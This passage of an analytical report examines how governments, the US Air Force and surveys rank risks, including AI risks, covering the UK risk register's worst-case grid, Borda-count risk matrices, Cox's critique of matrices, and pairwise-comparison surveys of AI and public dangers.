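The three forms of the risk fall in different places on the grid, and the middle form's place matches the real entry for cyberattacks. If the department chooses the middle form as its reasonable worst case, it scores a form that causes only 6% of the expected loss. The score excludes the mild attacks because they aren't the worst case, and it excludes the blackout if officials consider a blackout too extreme to be reasonable.

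Now suppose better AI triples the number of mild attacks, raises the yearly chance of the middle form from 5% to 12% and doubles that of the blackout. The expected annual loss rises from £425 million to £1.06 billion, but the entry stays in the same place on the grid because the middle form's chance within two years is now 23%, still inside the 5–25% band.

The choice of scenario also acts partly like a severity exponent. A department that picks a more extreme version of its risk gets a higher impact and a lower likelihood than if it had picked a milder one. Two departments with identical beliefs about their risks could therefore place them in opposite corners of the grid.

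The government sometimes avoids this by splitting a risk. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks have three entries in the 2026 grid: one with limited impact at 5–25%, one with significant impact at 1–5% and one with catastrophic impact below 1%. Together they show roughly how likelihood falls as damage rises. Splitting would suit cyberattacks too. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the 2023 register combined attacks on different infrastructure sectors into one "moderate" rating but separately listed a total failure of the electricity transmission system, which an attack could cause, as "catastrophic".

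Splitting a risk into separate entries can also mislead. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a single scenario can hide the cumulative risk from its many variations. If a successful attack on each of ten sectors has an independent 2% chance within two years, ten separate entries would each fall in the 1–5% band, though the chance of at least one such attack is 18%. Defence Online (2026) reported that the 2026 edition added separate cyberattack scenarios for data infrastructure, water and police systems. A reader has to combine these entries to find the chance of a serious attack on any of them.

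The case for a single scenario is that the register exists mainly for planning. The Cabinet Office explains in its *Risk assessment methodology* that it aims for a representative set of risks rather than a complete one, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital that gets generators for a national blackout can also use them in a local one. According to the Academy, the whole process assumes that preparing for the worst case also helps with milder and more probable ones. That assumption is reasonable for power cuts but weak for cyberattacks, because generators don't stop the theft of patients' records. Even where the assumption holds, a scenario that is good for planning can be a poor basis for ranking risks.

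A worse problem, as Covid-19 showed, is that the chosen scenario may be the wrong one. The government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks but had planned for influenza. In a House of Lords debate, a member recalled that officials had thought a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people (Parallel Parliament, 2023), but some 211,000 had died by the time of the debate. The government has since broadened its pandemic planning to cover all five routes of transmission. The 2026 scenario is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, with a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years.

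### AI as a chronic risk

The government divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are distinct events, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, that need an emergency response. Chronic risks erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government counts AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, so AI is not on the grid, which shows only acute risks.

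The UK Government covers chronic risks in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first released in July 2025. It describes 26 risks without scoring their likelihood or impact, because the government considers probabilistic assessments less effective for lasting, system-wide problems. Officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect each other. The AI entry concentrates on the most capable models and covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and tax revenue, and a possible arms race between countries. A diagram connects AI to sudden events, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but gives no estimate of how much more likely AI makes them.

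AI also affects the scores of acute risks. At every update, departments must provide evidence of how chronic risks worsen the events they are responsible for. For cyberattacks, the 2026 guide mentions that AI can automate attacks, speed them up and make them possible for less skilled people. The National Cyber Security Centre considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. That is within the two-year period of the 2026 register, so the estimate should already include it, but the guide doesn't show how much of the 5–25% comes from AI.

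None of the new risks the government describes in the guide is an AI risk in its own right. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, didn't promise an entry. In the answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jarvis said that the government treats AI as a chronic risk and that the science department has a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control. Jarvis added that the government reviews the national register to keep the scenarios most useful for emergency planning.

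There are good reasons to assess slow harms separately from sudden ones. The 2020 register put antimicrobial resistance on the same grid as fires and floods, although resistance has no start date and no single death toll. The Academy found that a worst case is hard to define for such risks and recommended assessing them in a separate but linked process. The government now does so.

But the separation makes some important comparisons impossible. Voice-clone fraud had the highest expected loss of the four risks in the first section's example, yet it would be missing from a ranking under the British system, which treats fraud as a chronic risk and gives it no score. The pandemic and the power-grid attack are both scored. Wrong medical advice has no obvious place on either list, except as one of the many effects of AI.

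AI's total effect is also hard to see when it is spread over many entries. For example, ten acute risks might each have a 10% chance of happening and an expected loss of £100 million a year. If AI raised each chance to 13%, no risk would change band, but the total expected loss would rise by £300 million a year, more than twice the expected loss of any single entry. A department responsible for one of the ten would see a small increase and might reasonably do little.

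A slow harm, such as overreliance on AI, can also lead to a sudden one. A hospital that gradually stops training staff to work without an AI system has a chronic problem, which becomes an emergency when the system fails. Departments are supposed to consider such connections, but they can easily neglect a harm with no score of its own until it causes an emergency.

The government could compare the two kinds of risk by estimating their annual losses, which works even for harm that doesn't come from a single event. AI-assisted fraud that costs £1 billion every year has the same expected annual loss as a flood with a 2% yearly chance of costing £50 billion. These estimates would be rough for jobs and rougher for public trust, but fraud losses would be easier to estimate because there are records of them.

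### What official reviewers criticised, and what changed

The Lords committee and the Academy both reviewed the 2019 assessment and agreed on many of its faults, including that it covered only two years. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Roger Hargreaves, who ran the unit responsible, had defended the short period in earlier evidence, saying that the direction a risk will take is less certain over longer periods. The government later extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks but kept two years for attacks.

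A short period suits a fast-changing threat only if officials update the assessment often. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, told the committee that the system overlooked risks that quickly go from unlikely to likely. The government used to revise the whole assessment every two years. Since 2025 it has been able to update individual risks as often as needed, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). This is probably the most useful of the changes for AI, because forecasters have badly misjudged its progress.

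The committee concluded that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily". Local emergency planners, businesses and volunteers struggled to get the information they needed. In 2023 the government based the public register directly on the classified assessment for the first time. It still withholds details to protect national security or commercial confidentiality, and some highly sensitive risks don't appear individually, so outsiders can't check whether the public ranking omits a risk that would be near the top.

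Secrecy also narrows the range of experts who can take part. The Academy warned that security restrictions separated the people who analysed threats from those who would respond to them, and that the process needed outsiders to prevent groupthink. On the pandemic scenario, for example, Hargreaves told the committee that there had been "absolute consensus" on influenza. Another witness, Piers Millett, said that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions of people. The University of Sheffield (2023), whose researcher led the review, says the Academy's findings contributed to changes in the 2023 assessment. The expert panels now include more outsiders, but the grid in the 2026 guide shows one position for each risk and no range, so readers can't see where the experts disagreed.

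The committee also found a bias against unlikely but very damaging risks. It doubted that the grid could be used to set priorities when likelihood estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. For example, an estimate of 0.9% to 9% spans three of the five likelihood bands. The Academy recommended basing decisions more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood, and proposed a trial of a grid that would plot impact against preparedness.

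That grid would show where Britain is least ready for a disaster, which the present one doesn't. Used alone, however, it wouldn't distinguish a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance from an equally severe one with a 20% chance, and a government with a limited budget needs to. A better grid would keep likelihood and show its uncertainty as a range. The Academy reported that the government implemented many of its recommendations in the next assessment. But the 2026 register still has one reasonable worst case for each risk, and its main grid still plots impact against likelihood. The government defends this format as a consistent way for planners and businesses to compare threats and decide what to do first.

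## The US Air Force's risk matrix and the Borda count

An official who can pay for only three projects needs a single ranking of the risks, but the British grid only sorts them into cells. In the 1990s the US Air Force and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, produced such a ranking by treating impact and probability as two voters and applying the Borda count.

### Breaking ties among 58 risks

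A team at the Air Force's Electronic Systems Center devised the risk matrix in 1995. Garvey and Lansdowne (1998) describe it in *Risk Matrix*, an article in the *Air Force Journal of Logistics*. Project staff met in a workshop, listed the project's requirements and asked what might prevent the available technology from meeting each one. They rated the impact of each risk on a five-level ordinal scale, from "negligible" to "critical" (the project fails), and put its probability in one of five bands, from 0–10% to 91–100%. A grid converted the two ratings into an overall risk rating of "low", "medium" or "high".

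Three ratings are too few for a long list. In one real application, seven risks tied for first place, 32 for second and 19 for third. When MITRE turned the matrix into an Excel program, it added the Borda count to reduce the ties:

b = (N − r₁) + (N − r₂)

N is the number of risks, r₁ is a risk's rank by impact and r₂ is its rank by probability. Each bracket equals the number of risks ranked below that risk on one criterion, so points are counted as they were for the panel of five judges, with two criteria in place of the judges. Tied risks each get the average of the places they occupy. The table applies the formula to the article's example, a project to buy aircraft radios.

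| Risk | Impact | Probability | Grid rating | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood algorithm, interface problems | Critical | 41–60% | High | 9 |
| Poor antenna performance | Serious | 61–90% | Medium | 8 |
| Pilots disagree about the controls | Minor | 91–100% | High | 6.5 |
| Different users in a joint project | Serious | 41–60% | Medium | 6.5 |
| Poor radio design | Critical | 0–10% | Medium | 6 |
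| Long wait for integrated circuits | Serious | 11–40% | Medium | 5 |
| Wrong power supply or connectors | Minor | 0–10% | Low | 1 |

The antenna is one of three "serious" risks, which tie for third to fifth place by impact. It therefore gets a rank of 4, which is worth three points. It ranks second by probability, which is worth five more.

The grid rated the pilots' disagreement above the antenna, although the antenna was also likely to cause trouble and could lead to major cost increases. The Borda count corrects this mistake, but it still puts the pilots' disagreement above the poor radio design, which could make the whole project fail. If the probabilities of the disagreement and the poor design are about 95% and 5%, this order agrees with expected loss only if a failed project costs less than 19 times as much as a small overrun.

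Garvey and Lansdowne consider it an advantage that the method needs only the two ratings. But this also means that two risks with the same impact level and probability band always get the same points, so 58 risks can have at most 25 different scores. In MITRE's *Risk Management Toolkit*, which cites a 1999 user's guide by Engert and Lansdowne, teams enter a single percentage for probability instead. That breaks more ties, but a risk at 51% then ranks at least one place above a risk at 50% for probability, and people in a workshop can't judge a difference that small.

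The program could also replace the probability of a problem with the probability that the plan to prevent it fails. By default, each task on schedule had a 10% chance of failing, and the plan failed if any task did. A plan with two such tasks had a 19% chance of failing, and a plan with ten had a 65% chance. Garvey and Lansdowne describe the result as an upper bound, but the program used it for ranking. A team could therefore move its risk up the list by dividing its plan into more tasks.

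### One place in frequency for one place in severity

The four risks in the first section's table all tie under this rule. Fraud is the most frequent, followed by medical advice, the grid attack and the pandemic, and the order by severity is the reverse, so each risk gets three points.

Suppose the organisers add either AI blackmail, with 10,000 cases a year costing $5,000 each, or a collapse of the payments system that happens once in 10,000 years and costs $500 billion. Each has an expected annual loss of $50 million, far below the others. The table shows points for frequency plus points for severity.

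| Risk | Original list | With blackmail | With payments collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 + 1 = **5** | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Wrong medical advice | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Power-grid attack | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 4 = **5** |
| AI blackmail | – | 3 + 0 = 3 | – |
| Payments collapse | – | – | 0 + 3 = 3 |

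Fraud wins in the first case because it is both more frequent and more severe than blackmail, while the other three risks are only more severe. The pandemic wins in the second case because it is both more frequent and more severe than the payments collapse. In each case, the winner depends on which new risk is added, even though that risk comes last.

Under the rule, one place in frequency counts as much as one place in severity, however large the gaps are. On the list with blackmail, fraud is five times as frequent as blackmail and medical advice is 50,000 times as frequent as the grid attack, but each gap counts as one place. If the pandemic cost $100 trillion, its expected annual loss would rise to $30 billion, but it would still have four points.

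A judge with a severity exponent gives severity the same weight in comparing every pair of risks. Under the Borda count, that weight depends on which other risks are on the list. For example, blackmail falls between fraud and the pandemic in frequency but not in severity, so including blackmail widens fraud's lead over the pandemic in frequency to four places and leaves fraud's deficit in severity at three.

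*Deflecting Arrow by Aggregating Rankings of Multiple Correlated Criteria According to Borda* (2016) defends using the Borda count for engineering decisions against the objection that Arrow's theorem rules it out. It cites work by the mathematician Donald Saari to argue that, among rules that assign points by rank, only the Borda count is rational and uses all the information in the rankings. But an analyst who knows the frequencies and severities can use their actual values, which the rankings leave out.

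### Cox's case against risk matrices

The Borda count uses the same ratings as the risk matrix, and those ratings have their own problems. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It may give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

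Coarse levels cause the first problem. The Air Force's scale would put fraud and medical advice in the top probability band, and the grid attack and the pandemic in the bottom one, although the grid attack is 67 times as frequent as the pandemic.

The second problem comes from the shape of the cells. On a graph of frequency against severity, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because twice the severity makes up for half the frequency. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves cut across them. A risk near the top of a low-rated cell can therefore have a higher expected loss than one near the bottom of a high-rated cell. On the Air Force's grid, suppose a minor problem costs $1 million and a moderate one costs $20 million. A 95% chance of the minor problem is rated "high" and has an expected loss of $950,000, while a 10% chance of the moderate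 one is rated "low" and has an expected loss of $2 million.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) describes three conditions for avoiding the worst of these errors. Every red risk should have a higher expected loss than every green one, a small increase in frequency and severity shouldn't turn a green risk straight to red, and risks of equal size should get the same colour as far as the grid permits. Cox proved that only one three-colour version of a three-by-three grid meets these conditions. Its left column and bottom row are green, its top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow. Colour reliably shows which of two risks is larger only when one is red and the other green, and if risks are spread evenly over this grid, only about one pair in eight fits that description.

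The theorem also requires the whole bottom row to be green, because the lowest probability band starts at zero and includes disasters so improbable that their expected loss is tiny. A consistent grid would therefore show an engineered pandemic in green. The Air Force's grid rates improbable "serious" and "critical" risks as medium, which is more cautious but breaks the theorem's conditions, as many other grids do. According to the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, most of the papers examined in one review had inconsistently coloured matrices, and some red cells were less risky than yellow ones.

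Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, and the larger spill gets the higher overall score. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. Voice-clone fraud would be underrated in the same way on a grid that rates the severity of a single case and puts all frequent events in the same top frequency level.

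### When the matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more frequent risks tend to be milder. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a two-by-two grid. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and each risk's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is rated "low" and has a frequency-severity product of 0.14, while a risk with a frequency of 0.15 and a severity of 0.6 is rated "medium" but has a product of only 0.09. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one, apart from ties at the boundary. Ranking by the matrix therefore gets each of these comparisons wrong, while choosing at random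 would get about half of them right.

Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that decades of risk management have made the most serious hazards rarer. Organisers also leave out harms that are both rare and trivial, and a society couldn't keep functioning if disasters on the scale of a pandemic happened every week, so a list that runs from fraud to pandemics consists mainly of frequent small harms and rare large ones. The risk management explanation is weaker for AI, since nobody has had decades to control its most serious hazards, but the other reasons still apply.

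Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, but the matrix didn't reverse the order of any low and medium risks, though its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of calculated risk. The researchers produced reversals only by adding four artificial infections that fitted the general pattern of the data, and they concluded that the problem was limited in practice.

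The study is only a partial defence of matrices. The frequencies came from records, but the researchers assigned the severities by judgment, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. TT virus, which is in the mildest class, is 300,000 times as frequent as HIV, so its calculated risk is 30 times as high. Few patients would accept that order. When the matrix and the calculation disagree, the severity numbers may be wrong rather than the matrix.

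### Discussion, scarce data and better scales

Vatanpour and colleagues want to keep matrices, because building one can get staff to discuss what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. They think the result should inform a decision but not determine it. The Air Force tool fits this description fairly well. Its workshops also produced a plan for each risk and a record for later projects, which are useful even if the ranking is poor. The benefit depends on how well the team defines its risks. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, notes that "compromise of sensitive information" could mean foreign espionage or the theft of a briefcase from a car, and that people can hardly agree on a rating for such a broad heading.

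Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, disputes another defence of matrices, that they suit subjects with little data, by arguing that the experts who guess at ratings could help to build a model instead. For earthquake damage, geologists can supply the rate and strength of earthquakes, and engineers can estimate the damage at each strength. This argument is less convincing for engineered pandemics, which have no comparable record, though even a wide range of frequencies is more informative than a cell labelled "unlikely".

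Wall also objects that a matrix contains unstated preferences about losses. In his earthquake model, the same forecast of costs counts as a significant risk if the decision maker regards anything above 20 units as a loss, but not if the threshold is above about 28. He reproduces a US Army grid whose scores equal 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the consequence level. A catastrophe that almost never happens and a marginal loss that is highly likely both score 2.8. The Army gives no reason for these weights, and a commander who uses the grid may not agree with them.

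Better scales can fix part of the problem. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, the analyst E. S. Levine proposed logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. If every level of frequency and severity is ten times the previous one, adding the two level numbers approximately ranks risks by expected loss, for the same reason that logarithms turned the score into a sum in the first section. Taking each level as the logarithm rounded down, the four risks score:

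- Fraud: 4 + 4 = 8
- Medical advice: 3 + 5 = 8
- Grid attack: −2 + 10 = 8
- Pandemic: −4 + 12 = 8

They tie again, but this tie is informative because their expected losses differ by a factor of only 2.5. Blackmail scores 4 + 3 = 7, below the others, and adding it doesn't change their scores. The method is still coarse, since two risks with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. It also requires a rough figure for each frequency, which removes some of the simplicity that makes matrices attractive. An organisation that wants to give disasters extra weight can multiply the severity level by an exponent such as 1.1 and publish the exponent.

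### Failure-mode scores

Engineers often add a third rating. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways a system could fail and score each one. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* gives the usual formula, in which each factor runs from 1 to 10:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

A high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice in time. A failure that kills patients (10) but is rare (2) and easy to notice (2) scores 40, as does a nuisance (2) that is fairly common (5) and harder to notice (4).

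Krisper objects that multiplication has no meaning on an ordinal scale, whose numbers are only labels. Raising occurrence from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 11%, whatever the real change in frequency. Krisper also asks whether a hazard is any less severe because someone can detect it. Detection reduces harm if it comes early enough. If doctors catch 900 of 1,000 wrong answers from a medical chatbot before acting on them, only 100 can hurt a patient. That reduction belongs in the frequency of harm, where the analyst can count it once and in real units.

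AI companies have started to use similar formulas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from a company that scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The middle bracket represents severity, but it doesn't include the number of people harmed or the money lost. The sudden, permanent loss of one person's files could therefore score higher than a week-long blackout that is equally frequent and detectable. The company says that a hazard with the lowest score is "localized", but the formula has no term for how far the harm spreads. The review gave the company 0% for how precisely it defined its method, partly because it was unclear how the company scored each component.

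The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, treats its levels more sensibly. According to Krisper, engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and add the levels instead of multiplying them. The total determines how strict the safety requirements are. The boundaries between levels are still a problem. One exposure level covers situations that occur "a few times a year" and the next covers those that occur once a month or more, so it is unclear where something that happens eight times a year belongs. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case down from the strictest class can halve the development effort, so manufacturers have a strong reason to choose the lower level.

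## Pairwise comparison in surveys of AI and public risks

Judges in a pairwise survey only have to say which of two risks is greater. They don't need to know where the organisers drew the line between "severe" and "catastrophic", as an expert rating each risk with those labels would. This makes each question easy, but a survey can include a great many questions.

### How many questions to ask

A list of n risks has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the 24 risks in the Delphi study make 276 pairs. In an American survey discussed below, respondents compared 60 pairs in a median of 12.6 minutes. At that pace, an expert would need almost an hour to compare all 276.

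Organisers usually divide the pairs among the judges. If each of the 214 experts who finished the Delphi study had compared 20 random pairs, every pair would have received about 15 votes. Organisers can also ask each judge for fewer comparisons. Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk (2026), in *Stability of Ranking-Dependent Pair-Wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, put the minimum at n−1, or 23 for 24 risks. That is just enough to connect all the risks through chains of comparisons, so one careless answer can misplace half the list and no other answer will reveal the error.

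The best-worst method is safer. A judge picks the top and bottom risks and compares every other risk with those two, which takes 2n−3 comparisons, or 45 for 24 risks. In one simulation with seven items, Tsyganok and colleagues found that comparing everything with the top two items was less sensitive to errors than the best-worst method. They also cite earlier work in which experts compared items more reliably when the items were far apart, but the order depends on the close pairs.

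In best-worst scaling, the judge sees a small set of risks, perhaps four, and picks the most and least serious. With four risks, those two picks settle five of the six pairs and leave open only the order of the middle two. But the judge has to keep all four risks in mind at once.

An adaptive survey chooses each question based on the judge's earlier answers. For example, a computer can place a new risk in a sorted list by asking the judge to compare it with the middle item, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Sorting 24 risks this way takes at most 89 of the 276 possible comparisons, and the computer infers the rest. But the judge can't contradict earlier answers on questions the survey never asks, so the organiser loses a way to check the judge's consistency.

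### Why compare instead of rate

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a theory of pairwise comparisons. He assumed that people's impressions of the same thing vary, so the share of judges who put A above B indicates how far apart A and B are. If 84% put A above B, A is one unit higher, and if 98% do, it is about two units higher. The unit is the typical variation in the difference between two impressions. Researchers can therefore measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of a crime, without asking anyone for a number. The Bradley–Terry model differs mainly in the curve that converts the distance between two items into the chance that a judge puts one above the other. Yamasaki proposes learning the curve from the data, which makes a tie more likely when there are too few answers to separate two items.

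In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman compared Americans' views of 100 dangers. He gives more practical reasons for asking respondents to compare risks in pairs. On a rating scale, a respondent can avoid hard choices by calling every risk a top priority. Two people who agree on the probability of a terrorist attack may also disagree about whether to call it "somewhat likely", which changes their ratings but not their comparisons.

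### Counting circular choices

Suppose a judge puts the pandemic above fraud because it is so much worse, fraud above wrong medical advice because it costs more in total, and medical advice above the pandemic because it happens every day. No ranking fits these three choices. Statisticians call them a circular triad, and they can count a judge's triads from the number of comparisons that each risk wins:

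c = n(n² − 1)/24 − ½ × Σ(wᵢ − (n − 1)/2)²

Here wᵢ is the number of wins for risk i. With four risks, a consistent judge produces 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and c = 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. If the judge above also puts all three risks ahead of the grid attack, the wins are 2, 2, 2 and 0, and c = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.

Mazzuchi, Linzey and Brunin (2007), in *A Paired Comparison Experiment for Gathering Expert Judgment*, applied this test to 14 specialists in aircraft wiring at a one-day workshop. The specialists compared 15 combinations of wire and surroundings, which differed in factors such as vibration, insulation and exposure to fluids. For each of the 105 pairs, they said which wire would fail sooner, once for broken wires and once for short circuits.

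Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would produce about 114 circular triads on average, out of a maximum of 140. The researchers kept an expert's answers only if chance would produce a count that low less than 5% of the time. By their formula, an expert could have about 97 circular triads and still pass. Even so, three experts failed the test on both kinds of fault, and two more failed it on broken wires. The remaining experts agreed more than chance would explain.

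If more than a third of a specialist panel can fail such a lenient test, organisers of AI risk panels should run it too, but they should be careful about dropping the judges who fail. A judge who looks only at severity will rarely make circular choices, while one who tries to balance severity against frequency sometimes will. Removing inconsistent judges could therefore leave a panel that favours simple rules. Circular choices are also harmless when the risks are nearly tied.

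### Academics compare six AI challenges

Some pairwise surveys ask judges which of two items is more important and by how much. *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025) used a common method of this kind, the analytic hierarchy process, with a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (strongest preference). A judge who considers A three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C, should consider A six times as important as C. A consistency ratio measures how far the answers depart from this rule, and analysts usually accept values up to 0.10.

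In 2024, 44 academics from Europe and the United States compared six challenges in 15 pairs. The analysis excluded six academics whose answers were too inconsistent, though 14 of the remaining 38 also exceeded the usual limit for inconsistency. Data privacy and security ranked first and ethical considerations second, together receiving 48.5% of the total weight. Regulation (17.1%) and economic disruption (16.6%) were almost level, followed by cultural resistance to AI and limited computing infrastructure.

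The survey is a weak guide to AI risk. Cultural resistance and limited infrastructure are mainly obstacles to using AI, so the list of six challenges mixes harms with obstacles that might slow those harms. Respondents came from one researcher's email list, worked in fields from engineering to economics, and needed only some familiarity with AI. The instructions also described both 5 and 7 as "strongly more important". One respondent was perfectly consistent because they rated all six challenges equal, reasoning that any of them could become a critical threat if nobody managed it.

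A deeper problem is that the scale is too short for rare disasters. If A is five times as important as B and B is five times as important as C, a consistent judge must rate A as 25 times as important as C, but the scale stops at 9. In the first section's example, one pandemic costs a hundred million times as much as one fraud.

Pairwise questions can also help when a list mixes causes and effects, which was a weakness of the Delphi study. *Navigating ethical minefields* (Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra, 2025) uses a method called DEMATEL to study connected risks of generative AI. Judges rate how strongly each item influences each of the others. Influence can run both ways, so each pair needs two questions, and a list of 24 risks would need 552.

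### The public's advice to OpenAI in 2023

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a survey in which the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked the public what would make AI safe. In June 2023, 1,000 people who broadly matched the US adult population chose between pairs of statements that completed a prompt ending "I want to make sure …". They could also add their own statements. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

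The survey ran on AllOurIdeas, a website from the sociologists who invented the format. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) wanted surveys to be greedy (respondents answer as many or as few questions as they like), collaborative (respondents contribute new items) and adaptive (the survey changes in response to what they contribute).

The organisers wrote 92 statements and participants added 44. Each statement's score, calculated from its wins and losses, is roughly the percentage of comparisons it would win. Participants wrote all of the top five, which scored from 63 to 67. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about one in 330. A fixed list would have missed these five statements, which is a good argument for letting expert panels add risks too.

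The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. The top three were oversight, understanding and governance, all of which concern how to deal with risks. Misuse came fourth, ahead of every other category of risk. "Advanced AI", which included AI systems taking over, came sixth. Worry about overbearing regulation ranked lowest by far. The organisers concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk.

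That conclusion depends heavily on the wording of the question. A voter may prefer "sufficient regulations" to a statement about misinformation because they think regulation would reduce misinformation and other harms too. A broad remedy has an advantage over any single harm it might prevent, however worried the voter is about that harm. The fourth-placed statement, that AI should help people and not hurt them, is even broader and hard to vote against.

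The wording "I want to make sure" also combines several judgments in one answer. A voter who prefers fact-checking to safeguards against biological weapons may think misinformation is more likely than a biological attack, consider it worse overall, or believe that fact-checking would work and the safeguards wouldn't. More votes would make the scores more precise, but no analysis could separate these reasons, because they all lead to the same vote.

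The winning statement has the same problem on its own. It said people should fully understand how AI works, and added that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". Someone who wanted better public education would vote for it, and so would someone who feared dependence. The Collective Intelligence Project used it as evidence of concern about overreliance and recommended that companies test for it. At a later discussion with OpenAI, some of the six participants explained what they meant. One worried that people would lose the ability to form their own opinions. Another feared that AI would make better decisions than people in every area, so governments would rely on it and people would lose control over their lives. Better AI could ease worries about unreliable answers, but it would worsen the problem the second participant described.

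The organisers also removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one that humanity shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all, so the survey could not show how many people would have put stopping AI first. OpenAI replied that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. The results are a useful record of what Americans wanted from AI companies in mid-2023, but they do not rank risks by expected harm.

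### Friedman's 100 public risks

Friedman avoided this problem by asking separate questions. About 3,000 Americans each compared 15 random pairs of risks on each of four dimensions, drawn at random from nine. The questions included which risk the federal government should spend more money to reduce, which killed more Americans in the previous year, which did more harm, which was more unfair to its victims and which the government had more responsibility to reduce. The list included all 69 risks that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, plus possible disasters such as nuclear war.

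The respondents answered 72% of the death toll comparisons correctly, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. But their spending priorities often didn't match the harm each risk causes. The table shows each risk's rank out of 100.

| Risk | Spending priority | Harm last year | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility | Harm in a disastrous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
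| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 | 3 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 58 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Cyberattacks | 17 | 42 | 34 | 4 | 28 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 96 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 88 | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| Alcohol use | 55 | 1 | 86 | 48 | 18 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 95 | 93 | 69 | 97 |

Perceived harm alone explained about a third of the variation in priorities. Adding perceived unfairness and government responsibility raised this to 83%. In a model with all the main factors, a risk that won ten percentage points more of its harm comparisons won only about one point more of its priority comparisons. The same increase in unfairness predicted a gain of about four points, and in government responsibility more than three. Friedman found the same pattern in 15 subgroups analysed separately, although the groups disagreed about particular risks. For example, Democrats ranked climate change sixth for spending,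 while Republicans ranked it 69th.

Friedman argues that "government should spend more on this" and "government has more responsibility for this" are different questions, because respondents put nuclear war first for responsibility but only 21st for spending. Friedman acknowledges that people may call a risk unfair to justify a priority they hold for other reasons. The data are correlations and can't rule this out. Friedman also didn't ask whether spending would work, so a low priority could mean that respondents thought the government could do little.

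AI's low rank is out of date because the survey took place years before ChatGPT. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The two surveys asked questions too different to measure the change precisely. Friedman's distinction between harm and priority is more likely to still hold than any one risk's rank. An AI panel could use it by asking about unfairness and responsibility as well as harm.

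### Working out a judge's weights

Friedman's questions about harm and deaths covered yearly totals, which combine frequency with severity, so the answers can't show how respondents weigh the two.

Separate comparisons of frequency, severity and priority do not show how much weight a judge gives severity relative to frequency. Suppose a judge says that fraud is more frequent than an engineered pandemic, but that the pandemic is more severe and deserves priority. Severity has outweighed frequency, but an exponent of 0.5 on severity could produce that result if the gap in frequency were small, while a large gap might require an exponent of 2.

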